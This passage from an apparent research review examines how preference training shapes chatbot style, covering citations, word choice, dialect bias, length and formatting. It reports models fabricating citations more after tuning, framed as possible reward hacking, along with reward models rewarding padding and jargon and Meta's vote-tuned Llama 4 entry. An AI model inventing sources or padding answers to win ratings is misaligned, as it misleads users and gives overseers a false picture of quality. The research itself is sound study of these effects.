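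The judges therefore responded to how a reference list looked, but had little ability to tell whether the references pointed to useful sources. This means the effect of citations on reward depends on which model supplies the labels. Training against Skywork-Critic's judgements would, if anything, favour fewer citations from a wider range of sources.

### Trust in answers with and without citations

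The effect of citations on readers has better evidence, because researchers can add citations to an answer without changing its text. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. After GPT-4 had written an answer of at most three sentences, the website added no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. The citations were either valid ones, found by searching Google for pages relevant to the answer, or random ones, taken from other participants' questions.

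Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so in this experiment trust depended on whether there were any citations rather than how many. If readers in general react this way, a model gains little credibility by adding more citations after the first.

Random citations earned less trust than valid ones. In the regression, having a citation added 0.394 points, and having a random one subtracted 0.268. An answer with random citations would therefore still score about 0.13 points higher than an answer with none, although a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent when each person had supplied about ten of them, so the standard errors for all these estimates are too small.

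People could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Those who looked reported less trust. Either the addresses lowered their trust or they looked because they already had doubts. When people looked at random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and the increase was the same whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. Ding and colleagues may have found a difference because an address taken from another person's question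 may look out of place at a glance, whereas a broken link can look plausible until someone clicks on it.

References also raised trust more among people with less education. This fits the suggestion that citations impress experts less, although people with degrees aren't necessarily experts in the subject of an answer.

### How often cited sources support the claims

Trusting a citation without checking it would be reasonable if citations were nearly always good. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tested whether they are, using 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities on subjects including medicine, law and programming. They collected answers from ten models that search the web, downloaded the cited pages where they could, and had GPT-4o mini compare 761,495 citations with their sources.

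In 30.6% of cases, the source did not support the sentence that cited it, or the sentence distorted what the source said. Most citations either fully supported their sentence or didn't support it at all. A sentence with a failed citation may still be true and have better support elsewhere, but a reader who trusts it because of the citation is relying on evidence the source doesn't provide.

Seo and colleagues also judged 27.1% of the citations to come from an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog cited in answer to a medical question. The two problems often affected different models. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3% of citations, the lowest rate of the ten models, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. For GPT-5, the figures were 42.3% and 8.0%.

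These rates depend on an automated judge, which agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200, and on which pages could be downloaded. Seo and colleagues retrieved only 58% of the distinct web addresses. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because forums and question-and-answer sites were especially likely to block downloads. That is a good argument for the rate of unsuitable sources, but it is less clear why the missing pages would support the claims citing them less often than the retrieved pages do.

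The number of citations in an answer is only a weak guide to their quality. As answers contained more citations, the share of citations that misrepresented their sources fell from 35% to 28%, but the share from unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%. A rater who always chose the answer with more citations would therefore tend to get slightly more faithful citations to slightly worse sources.

### Does preference training increase citing?

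Nobody seems to have trained a model on votes like those from Search Arena and then measured how its citing changed. The nearest evidence on the optimization link comes from Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, who compared successive training stages of three open models. Each version answered 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine under four different prompts. These are the average numbers of citations per answer:

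| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

Preference training with DPO increased the number of citations by more than half in all three models, after SFT had already produced a larger increase. This compares models just before and just after preference training, so it is good evidence that DPO made these models cite more. It doesn't show that the preference data rewarded citations themselves. One prompt asked for at least two citations, and another said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, so some of the increase may come from models following instructions better. DPO may also have made the answers longer, leaving more room for citations.

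Many of the cited works do not exist. For questions about real but little-known works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Most of the rise came with SFT, which multiplied the odds of fabrication by 10 across all questions. After DPO the odds were 17 times those of the base models, and the last stage did not raise them further. Base models rarely cited anything, so their low rate does not show that they cited more accurately.

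Asking the tuned models for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. A prompt that asked only for a long answer raised it to 45%, so length explains only part of the effect. Naboulsi had predicted that if models were learning to fabricate because it was rewarded, fabrication would rise most steeply for little-known works. It did not, either in the original 12 models or in the expanded set of 15.

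Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the tuned version of OLMo 2 above the base version in 86% of pairs, mainly because the tuned version cited more. But the model was trained on answers from base and tuned Tülu 3 models, not on human votes. The result therefore shows that tuning changes citations in a similar way in two model families, but is only weak evidence about whether raters would reward the change.

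In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) trained models on human preferences about which sentences need citations. They showed 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair needed a citation more. People chose medical claims most consistently. After DPO on about 1,200 of these choices, five models agreed with people more often, with an average relative increase of 5.76%. The smallest Llama model, which started no better than chance, improved by 11.8%, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model got slightly worse. Ando and Harada did not measure whether the training changed how many citations the models put in their own answers.

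## Word choice and the raters' English

Scholarly words may make a text sound expert, but unlike a citation, they give a rater nothing to check. ChatGPT became known for overusing some such words, above all "delve".

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024 in abstracts from PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research. When they had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts from summaries of real papers, it used the word 183 times per million words. They identified 21 words, including "intricate", "realm" and "underscore", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had spread through published abstracts for no obvious scientific reason. Most of these words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing the frequencies in its training text,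 and later stages of training became the main suspected cause.

### Words that become more common after tuning

In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for words that a tuned model uses more than its base model, then tested whether people prefer texts that contain them.

They took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, before language models were in wide use, and gave the first half of each to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B to continue. GPT-4o removed repetition and stray comments from the results. These are some of the words whose frequency rose most:

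| Word | Base model, per million words | Tuned model, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,342% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,193% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,590% |

The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them significantly more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The list includes 28 of 32 words that earlier research had named as typical of language models.

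The largest increases are imprecise. The base model's output was about two million words long, so a rate of 0.6 per million means roughly one occurrence. "Nuanced" clearly became much more common, but with two more occurrences in the base text, the increase would have been closer to 30-fold than 84-fold. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar.

As in other comparisons of base and tuned models, SFT could also explain the difference, since a model can learn vocabulary directly from example answers. Juzek and Ward argue that preference training (DPO, in this case) is the most plausible cause because nobody has shown that SFT causes the overuse of words, but that lack of evidence is not strong support for DPO.

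### Choosing between two abstracts

The second step tests the rater link. Juzek and Ward had the tuned Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, and kept those of 90 to 110 words. They scored each version by adding up the scores of its words:

score of a word = percentage increase from base to tuned model ÷ 1,000

For each abstract, the researchers paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then selected 30 pairs with large score differences and similar lengths. The average scores were 7.2 and 1.7. They showed the pairs to 400 people and asked which version they preferred overall. They recruited from countries in the Global South where English is an official or common language, because AI companies often hire raters in that region. About 90% of the participants were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia.

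In 4,039 choices, the recruits picked the version with more such words 52.4% of the time. Both versions had the same topic and length. Juzek and Ward read the pairs and saw no other consistent difference, but they could not rule one out.

For the experiment, Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained any of their original 21 words, including "delve" and "underscore", because people might recognize those words as signs of AI. The result therefore concerns the less famous words on the list.

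### How much a preference of 52.4% could change a model

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap between the two versions is

log(0.524 ÷ 0.476) ≈ 0.096

The exponential tilt from the first section then multiplies the model's odds of writing the word-rich version by exp(0.096/β), which is 2.6 when β is 0.1 and 6.8 when β is 0.05. A model that began by writing such a version 10% of the time would then write one 23% of the time at the first value of β and 43% at the second.

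The calculation assumes that the recruits had the same tastes as a developer's raters, that the reward captured those tastes exactly, and that training reached its optimum. It also treats the gap as typical, but Juzek and Ward chose pairs that differed as much as possible in these words. Two ordinary answers would differ less, so the gap would presumably be smaller.

The gap also applies to whole abstracts rather than to any one word. If four words contributed equally to it, each would account for 0.024, and the odds of using any one of them would rise by a factor of only 1.3 when β is 0.1, or 1.6 when β is 0.05.

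These factors are far too small to explain the rise of "nuanced". For a single word to become 84 times as common, the reward gap would have to be about 0.44 when β is 0.1, which means that raters would choose a text with the word 61% of the time over an otherwise equal text without it. When β is 0.05, they would have to choose it 55.5% of the time. The recruits in fact tended to reject abstracts with "nuanced":

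| Pairs | Chose the word-rich version | Factor when β is 0.1 | Factor when β is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 52.4% | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Without "nuanced" | 54.5% | 6.1 | 37 |
| With "nuanced" | 46.6% | 0.26 | 0.07 |

If Llama's training had followed these recruits' choices, the model should have used "nuanced" less often. Judging by the averages, only about eight pairs contained the word, and Juzek and Ward noticed the difference after the fact, so the difference may be a coincidence. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off. In that case, raters may have liked "nuanced" when they supplied the preferences for Llama and turned against it once it became known as typical of chatbots. SFT could also have introduced the word even if raters never preferred it.

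The 2024 study had already found a similar reaction to "delve". Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without their 21 words. When the version with the words had "delve" in its first sentence, about 58% preferred the version without them. Participants had no significant preference in the remaining pairs. The abstracts with these words may also have been worse, because ChatGPT had to include the words whether or not they suited the content. But if people did recognize "delve" as typical of AI writing, a word that once made text seem credible can come to make readers distrust it, and preferences measured now may differ from those that shaped the models.

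### The strength of the evidence

The 52.4% preference is less certain than the reported tests suggest. Juzek and Ward's main test (p < 0.01) treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although they came from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and they report its estimate of 0.524 as highly significant, but they tested it against zero rather than 0.5, the share expected from guessing. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.016 and a 95% interval from roughly 49% to 56%, so the recruits may have had no general preference for these words.

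Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8% of the recruits, most of them for failing attention checks, and cite other online studies with similar rates. The exclusions removed people who were clicking at random, but they may also have removed raters who were reading in a hurry. One explanation Juzek and Ward offer is that hurried raters skim unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality. An experiment that keeps only careful readers would underestimate this effect.

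The evidence linking the models' vocabulary to the raters is suggestive at best. The words became more common after tuning, but nobody outside Meta can examine the preferences used to tune Llama. OpenAI could examine its own when it investigated ChatGPT's overuse of words for creatures, a case described later.

### Does "delve" come from African business English?

One popular explanation is that the models learned their vocabulary from the people who helped train them. In April 2024, the *Guardian* newsletter *TechScape: How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* argued, without giving figures for Nigeria, that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that African workers had passed the word on to ChatGPT.

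The proposed route partly involves supervised fine-tuning (SFT), since, according to the newsletter, workers supplied example inputs and outputs in their own English. Preference training could have the same effect only if the workers chose answers with words familiar to them, which is a separate claim.

That same month the investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians said that such words are ordinary in their formal writing. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) quotes several replies. One Nigerian wrote that schools teach these words and that people used them in formal writing long before AI. Another reader pointed out that people who learn English mainly from books use more bookish words. These accounts make the hypothesis plausible, but they don't show that Nigerians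 use "delve" more than others do.

Counts of the word give mixed results. Juzek and Ward (2024) searched the International Corpus of English and found no national variety that used their 21 words especially often. Most of its national collections have only about a million words, too few to measure a rare word well. Ugwuanyi searched a much larger corpus of online news and found that "delve into" was most frequent in places including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and that Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top.

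Ugwuanyi's ranking doesn't quite refute the newsletter, which claimed only that Nigerians use "delve" more than people in England and the United States. Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still be above both. The ranking is also based on news rather than business English. The corpus runs from 2010 to the present, so some of the text was probably written with chatbots. The overall rate of "delve into" stayed between 1.47 and 1.69 per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023.

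Speech has changed too, so even recent transcripts are a doubtful baseline for human word choice. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues examined unscripted podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), a study they later extended. They compared how often each word was used with a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above this benchmark 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell below the benchmark, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above it.

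### A natural experiment with Nigerian raters

Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tried to test the influence of Nigerian raters directly. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In March 2024, workers in Nigeria lost access to Remotasks, a platform where Scale AI hired people for this kind of work. If Meta used Scale AI's workers, which Chooi thinks is highly likely, Nigerians may have helped to tune Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1.

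Chooi had the base and tuned versions of both models answer the same prompts, then compared how often pairs of adjacent words occurred in their answers and in samples of Nigerian and American English. The comparison used Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of text use every pair at the same rate and 1 when they share no pairs.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
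|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Tuning moved Llama 2 closer to Nigerian English relative to American English, and it moved Llama 3.1 slightly the other way. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the changes are tiny, and in absolute terms both models moved away from both varieties. Both base models were also closer to the Nigerian sample than to the American one, which is odd for models trained largely on American web text. This is probably because the two samples contain different kinds of writing. If so, the shifts after tuning may reflect a change of genre rather than national variety, as Chooi acknowledges.

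The word pairs behind the shift also suggest formality. Tuned Llama 2 favoured sequences such as "it is" and "is not", as the Nigerian texts did, while tuned Llama 3.1 favoured "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi cites research showing that formal English is a mark of education in Nigeria, so Nigerian raters might well prefer it. But Meta changed much else between the two models, including the supervised fine-tuning data.

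The counts for "delve" are too small to settle the question, but they don't suggest that Nigerian raters were the main source of the word. It was four times as frequent in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but that ratio rests on only five occurrences in about 400,000 words. In samples of roughly equal size, its count rose after tuning from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 therefore used the word at least as often as Llama 2, even though Nigerian workers probably had no part in tuning it.

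Raters may also set aside their own English at work. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with data workers in India, Kenya, Nigeria and other countries, who felt constrained by strict quality rules that reflected Western norms. Raters who did this would favour whatever English the instructions defined as correct.

### Reward models and African American Language

If rewards favour standard English, reward models should score other varieties lower. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models for bias against African American Language (AAL), a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black Americans speak. Some of the models were ordinary reward models, and others were DPO models with an implicit reward.

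Mire and colleagues took 1,843 preference pairs in mainstream American English from RewardBench, the test set that Leng and colleagues used to study stated confidence. They translated the prompts and answers into African American Language with rules that change grammar and spelling but are meant to keep the meaning. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the translation. Their accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream American English, but favoured the answer that revealed the PIN when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

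The models also scored the mainstream version of an answer 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations higher than its AAL translation, a large difference for texts with the same content. Even when the prompt was in AAL, every model scored answers in mainstream English higher, so training a chatbot on these scores would make it less likely to reply in the user's own variety of English.

However, the results changed when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 texts that people had written or spoken in AAL, and human translations of them into mainstream English. Six models favoured the mainstream versions, nine favoured the AAL versions, and two had no significant preference. Most of these texts came from social media and the models scored them without a prompt, so the comparison was unlike a reward model's normal task. But the rule-based machine translations were also somewhat unnatural. AAL speakers rated the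 naturalness of their spelling changes at about 3 out of 5, and a reward model might penalize strange spelling in any dialect.

The evidence for the reward link is good for machine-translated answers but uncertain for natural AAL. It also doesn't show whether raters disliked the dialect or rarely saw it. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the preference data and think this partly explains the lower accuracy.

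### Replying in the user's variety

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tracked the effect through training. They wrote versions of 287 requests in standard American English, in formal and informal styles, and in six other varieties, including British English, AAL and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English). They collected replies from ten series of open models whose developers had released every stage of tuning.

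To measure how far a model adapts, they compared its replies to two versions of the same request:

convergence = difference in dialect features between the replies ÷ difference in dialect features between the requests

A value of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all. For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. DPO reduced convergence towards British spelling in nine of the ten series and towards informal English in all ten. AAL features were already rare in the base models' replies and almost vanished after SFT, though tuned models could still produce them on request.

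Formal English was the exception, as OLMo 2 7B still adapted to formal requests after DPO, with a score of 0.141. These before-and-after comparisons are good evidence that preference training makes replies more standard and less informal.

The uniform replies hide differences in what training favours. Kou and colleagues took two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and calculated how DPO had changed the probability of each:

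change = log(probability after DPO ÷ probability before DPO) ÷ length of the reply

matching bonus = (change for matching reply − change for standard reply, given the dialect request) − (the same difference, given the standard request)

The change is DPO's implicit reward, apart from β and the adjustment for length. A negative bonus means DPO discouraged the matching reply more for a dialect speaker than for a user of standard English. For AAL, the bonus was negative in nine of the ten series. In OLMo 2 7B it was −0.018 per token, or −1.8 over a reply of 100 tokens, which corresponds to a sixfold reduction in the odds of the matching reply.

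Kou and colleagues found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAL and Singlish in all ten series, after adjusting for reply length and how likely the replies had been before DPO. But they chose this test after seeing some of the data. Their planned analysis showed an effect in the same direction in nine series, but it was statistically clear in only two. The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary, so it cannot show that a variety's social prestige made the difference.

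This may be because the preference data contain so little dialect. Only 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo 2 7B's preference data, and 0.64% of those in Tülu 3's, had recognizable dialect features. To see whether different data changed the outcome, Kou and colleagues repeated the DPO training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with extra pairs in which the preferred reply was in AAL or Singlish. Adding up to 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on features outside the extra pairs. With 60,000, a third of the data, the model adapted more to its users, but it also put dialect into replies to people who wrote in standard English.

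A more balanced set of pairs, including some that penalized unwanted or exaggerated dialect, avoided that problem. But the model still used some dialect when users explicitly asked for standard English, and the method had much less effect on Qwen3 8B. Users also may not always want a chatbot to use dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

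## Structure, length, jargon and impersonal tone

Besides formal English, the authoritative style of chatbots includes lists with bold headings, long answers, technical terms and an impersonal tone. Raters might like these features because they make an answer more useful, or because they make it look more thorough. A reward model might also score them far higher than raters do.

### Changing one feature at a time

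Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people with reward models on five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To get pairs of answers that differed in one feature and little else, they had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to take it out again, and compared the two rewrites. Rewriting an answer to add jargon may also change its tone or tidy its grammar, but with two rewrites these side effects should appear in both versions. In one illustration, exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure in the plain answer and "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in the version with jargon.

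For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided the winner. Bharadwaj and colleagues then scored the same pairs with four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preferences. The table shows how often the version with more of the feature won.

| Added feature | Raters chose it | Reward models scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
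| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The reward models also favoured vague answers in about 61% of pairs, more often than people did. They favoured flattering answers slightly less often than people, who chose them in about half of pairs. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

Reward models and raters disagreed on about 15% of pairs for structure, but on more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. If their choices about jargon were unrelated, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs, given the shares in the table (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). The reward models therefore predicted people's choices about jargon no better than chance.

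The raters did not always agree with one another either. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing between two answers at random would average 0.75, and the actual scores were 0.72 for length and 0.74 for flattery. Even an excellent reward model would often disagree with such noisy majorities, so the overall shares are better evidence for these two features than the disagreement rates. Agreement was higher for vagueness (0.86), but the three raters for that feature were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

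### Real tastes and exaggerated ones

Raters do prefer structured answers. When two versions had roughly the same content, they chose the list-like one about nine times out of ten, and the reward models chose it about as often. The instructions may have inflated this figure, because they told raters to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers.

Results differed for jargon, which raters rejected four times out of five but reward models favoured almost half the time. The training data may explain this gap. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. People who dislike jargon may still choose an answer that contains it because it is better informed, and the reward model then learns to reward the jargon as well as the information. The people who supplied the training data may also have had different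 tastes from those in the experiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat all the training labels as human choices, which may not be true of every dataset in the collection.

Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but the opposite signs matter more than the sizes. On average, people slightly preferred responses with less of a feature, while reward models favored responses with more.

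The 47.5% share for jargon is close to neutral, so training on these rewards would probably leave jargon about as common as before, whereas training on the raters' own judgements would remove it. The shares count how often a version scored higher, not by how much, so the average reward could still favour or penalise jargon. The evidence that the reward models would teach a chatbot to write longer answers is stronger, since they gave higher scores to padding that people rejected.

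Even a genuine preference for structure can lead a chatbot to overuse it. In the training pairs, structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time. If a reward model applied this preference to every question, then by the tilting formula in the first section, training against it with β at 0.1 would raise the share of list-like answers from 10% to about 98%. The chatbot would then use lists for nearly everything, including questions that call for a paragraph of argument. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot against any of these rewards, so their results show a failure in the reward link but do not test the optimization link.

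### Correcting the reward models

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to add a given feature to the losing answer in training pairs where neither answer had it. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary preference pairs. For jargon, this gives the models examples in which the answer with added jargon is the worse one.

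Average disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. The improvement was statistically clear only for vagueness (23 points) and jargon (17 points), while the 3-point improvement for length was well within the margin of error. When the researchers corrected for length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models' preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the raters' 20.9%. Their preference for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%.

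Disagreement rose by about 4 to 5 points for structure and flattery, though both changes could be due to chance. The method always attaches the feature to the worse answer, so it trains models to penalize that feature in general. This is appropriate for padding but not for lists, which people liked and which the reward models already scored much as people did. A developer would therefore need to measure what raters think of a feature before training a model against it.

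### Length and formatting in public votes

Concern about length is older than this experiment. By 2024, chatbots had been gaining on automated tests such as AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, partly by writing more, and the test's developers added a correction for length. In August of that year the group that ran Chatbot Arena did the same for human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds the style of each answer to the Bradley–Terry model, as Miroyan and colleagues later did with citations. The difference in length enters as a proportion:

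length difference = (tokens in A − tokens in B) ÷ (tokens in A + tokens in B)

LMSYS measured the difference in length relative to the lengths of the two answers, so an answer of 40 tokens counts as much longer than one of 20, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens count as nearly equal. It treated the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases in the same way, then put all four features on a common scale.

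The coefficient for length was 0.249, so between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of votes. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019) each added less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

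The correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. Style was not the only reason for GPT-4o mini's high rank. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, Lambert read its matchups against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noticed GPT-4o mini's "distinctive list-and-line-breaks-style", but also that Claude refused too many requests.

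Formatting has small coefficients on Arena partly because visitors there compared answers that differed in many ways. The raters who chose structure nine times out of ten compared two versions of one answer, which differed almost only in formatting. LMSYS also measured the number of lists in an answer, and a fourth list presumably adds less than the first. The results on length differ for a similar reason. The padded answers in the experiment added little information, while longer answers on Arena often contain more.

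The main weakness of correcting for length is that the corrected ranking can penalize thoroughness as well as padding. LMSYS points out that an answer to a reasoning problem may be both longer and better because it works through the steps, and the calculation would attribute some of that improvement to length.

Later data show the same preference. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that sometimes asks users to compare two answers mid-conversation. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. More than half of the users had an advanced or professional degree, so the preference is not limited to people with little education. Users also tended to favour answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, although slower models may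 simply give better answers.

Preferences also depend on the question. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how users' tastes vary with the prompt. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. Complex language helped in mathematics and coding but hurt in most requests for practical guidance. Users strongly disliked tentative answers. Over the same period, answers from OpenAI's and Google's models became more assertive, while answers from Anthropic's changed little. This fits the idea that developers follow users' tastes, but Caoui did not examine how developers trained the models.

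Arena's text ranking now corrects for style by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which tracks the version dated 28 October 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections from May 2026 for votes cast during ordinary chats, one for the side of the screen on which an answer appears and one for models from the same company as the earlier replies. Rankings of models that search the web are an exception, and LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that they returned to the uncorrected formula in August 2025 because style had different effects there. These corrections change the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model fitted to raw votes will still favour long answers.

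### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 Meta showed how much a model could gain from being tuned for these votes. Its launch announcement advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena later said that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The publicly released version later ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

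Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized entries. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name but did not say that the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, had said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Meta had used different models for different tests.

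Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests. The Decoder (2025) found that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. This is suggestive evidence for the optimization link, since a developer that aimed for votes produced the length and formatting that voters favour. But Meta said only that it had tuned the model to be more conversational, so outsiders cannot tell whether the style came from preference training or example answers. The two versions may also have differed in substance.

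The style was closer to an enthusiastic friend's than to an expert's. The same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also corrected the ranking for tone and emoji, and the Llama 4 entry fell. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in about 64% of contests. Emoji had almost no effect of their own, with a coefficient of −0.004, so they probably just accompanied the cheerful tone.

### Markdown and em dashes

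Formatting may come from the text that base models learn from as well as from raters. Much of that text uses Markdown, a notation in which asterisks mark bold text and hyphens mark list items. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, proposes that this also explains why some chatbots use so many em dashes. On this account, models learn from Markdown to mark the boundaries between ideas with dashes and other symbols. When asked for plain prose, they drop headings and lists but keep the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. Tuning then strengthens or weakens the habit.

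Freeburg asked 12 tuned models for essays on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write plain prose and avoid Markdown. These are some of the results, in em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Model | No instruction | Plain prose requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

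The instruction removed nearly all the Markdown from every model's output. GPT-4.1 kept most of its dashes, as the hypothesis predicts. In a further test, it still used 3.86 dashes per 1,000 words when told not to use any. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped almost all of its dashes, although the instruction did not mention them. Human writers averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that AI wrote the text.

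These results show that models differ greatly, but not why. Across Freeburg's 12 models, those that used more Markdown also tended to use more dashes, with a correlation of about 0.57. This is mild support for the Markdown explanation, and it is weakened by the fact that seven of the models come from just two companies. Freeburg did not measure how dashes are used in training data or ask raters whether they like them. Freeburg concedes that raters might favour em dashes simply because they sound educated, in which case the dash would be a credibility cue largely unrelated to Markdown.

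The only comparison of a base model with its tuned version goes against the idea that tuning amplifies em dash use. Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words as a base model and none after tuning, while its Markdown features fell from 28 to 5. Freeburg concludes that whether tuning amplifies or suppresses em dashes depends on the developer. That may be right, but Freeburg acknowledges that it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since amplification can explain frequent dashes and suppression can explain rare ones.

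### Human-like and impersonal tone

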